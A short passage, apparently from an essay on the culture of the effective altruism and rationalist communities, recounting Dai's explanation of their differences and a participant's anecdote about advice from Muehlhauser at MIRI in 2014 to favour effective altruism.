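Dai guessed that the difference arose because professional philosophers and people from hedge funds had founded effective altruism, so it may have attracted people who cared more about conventional prestige, while rationalists enjoyed big ideas and being contrary. The participant who had known Shulman and Muehlhauser told a story that supports this. In 2014, in MIRI's offices, Muehlhauser advised the participant that people should stop building the rationalist community and build effective altruism instead, because it was less embarrassing and would appeal more to the competent and powerful. This helped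 persuade the participant to join the Centre for Effective Altruism within a year, and they now consider it some of the worst advice they have ever received.
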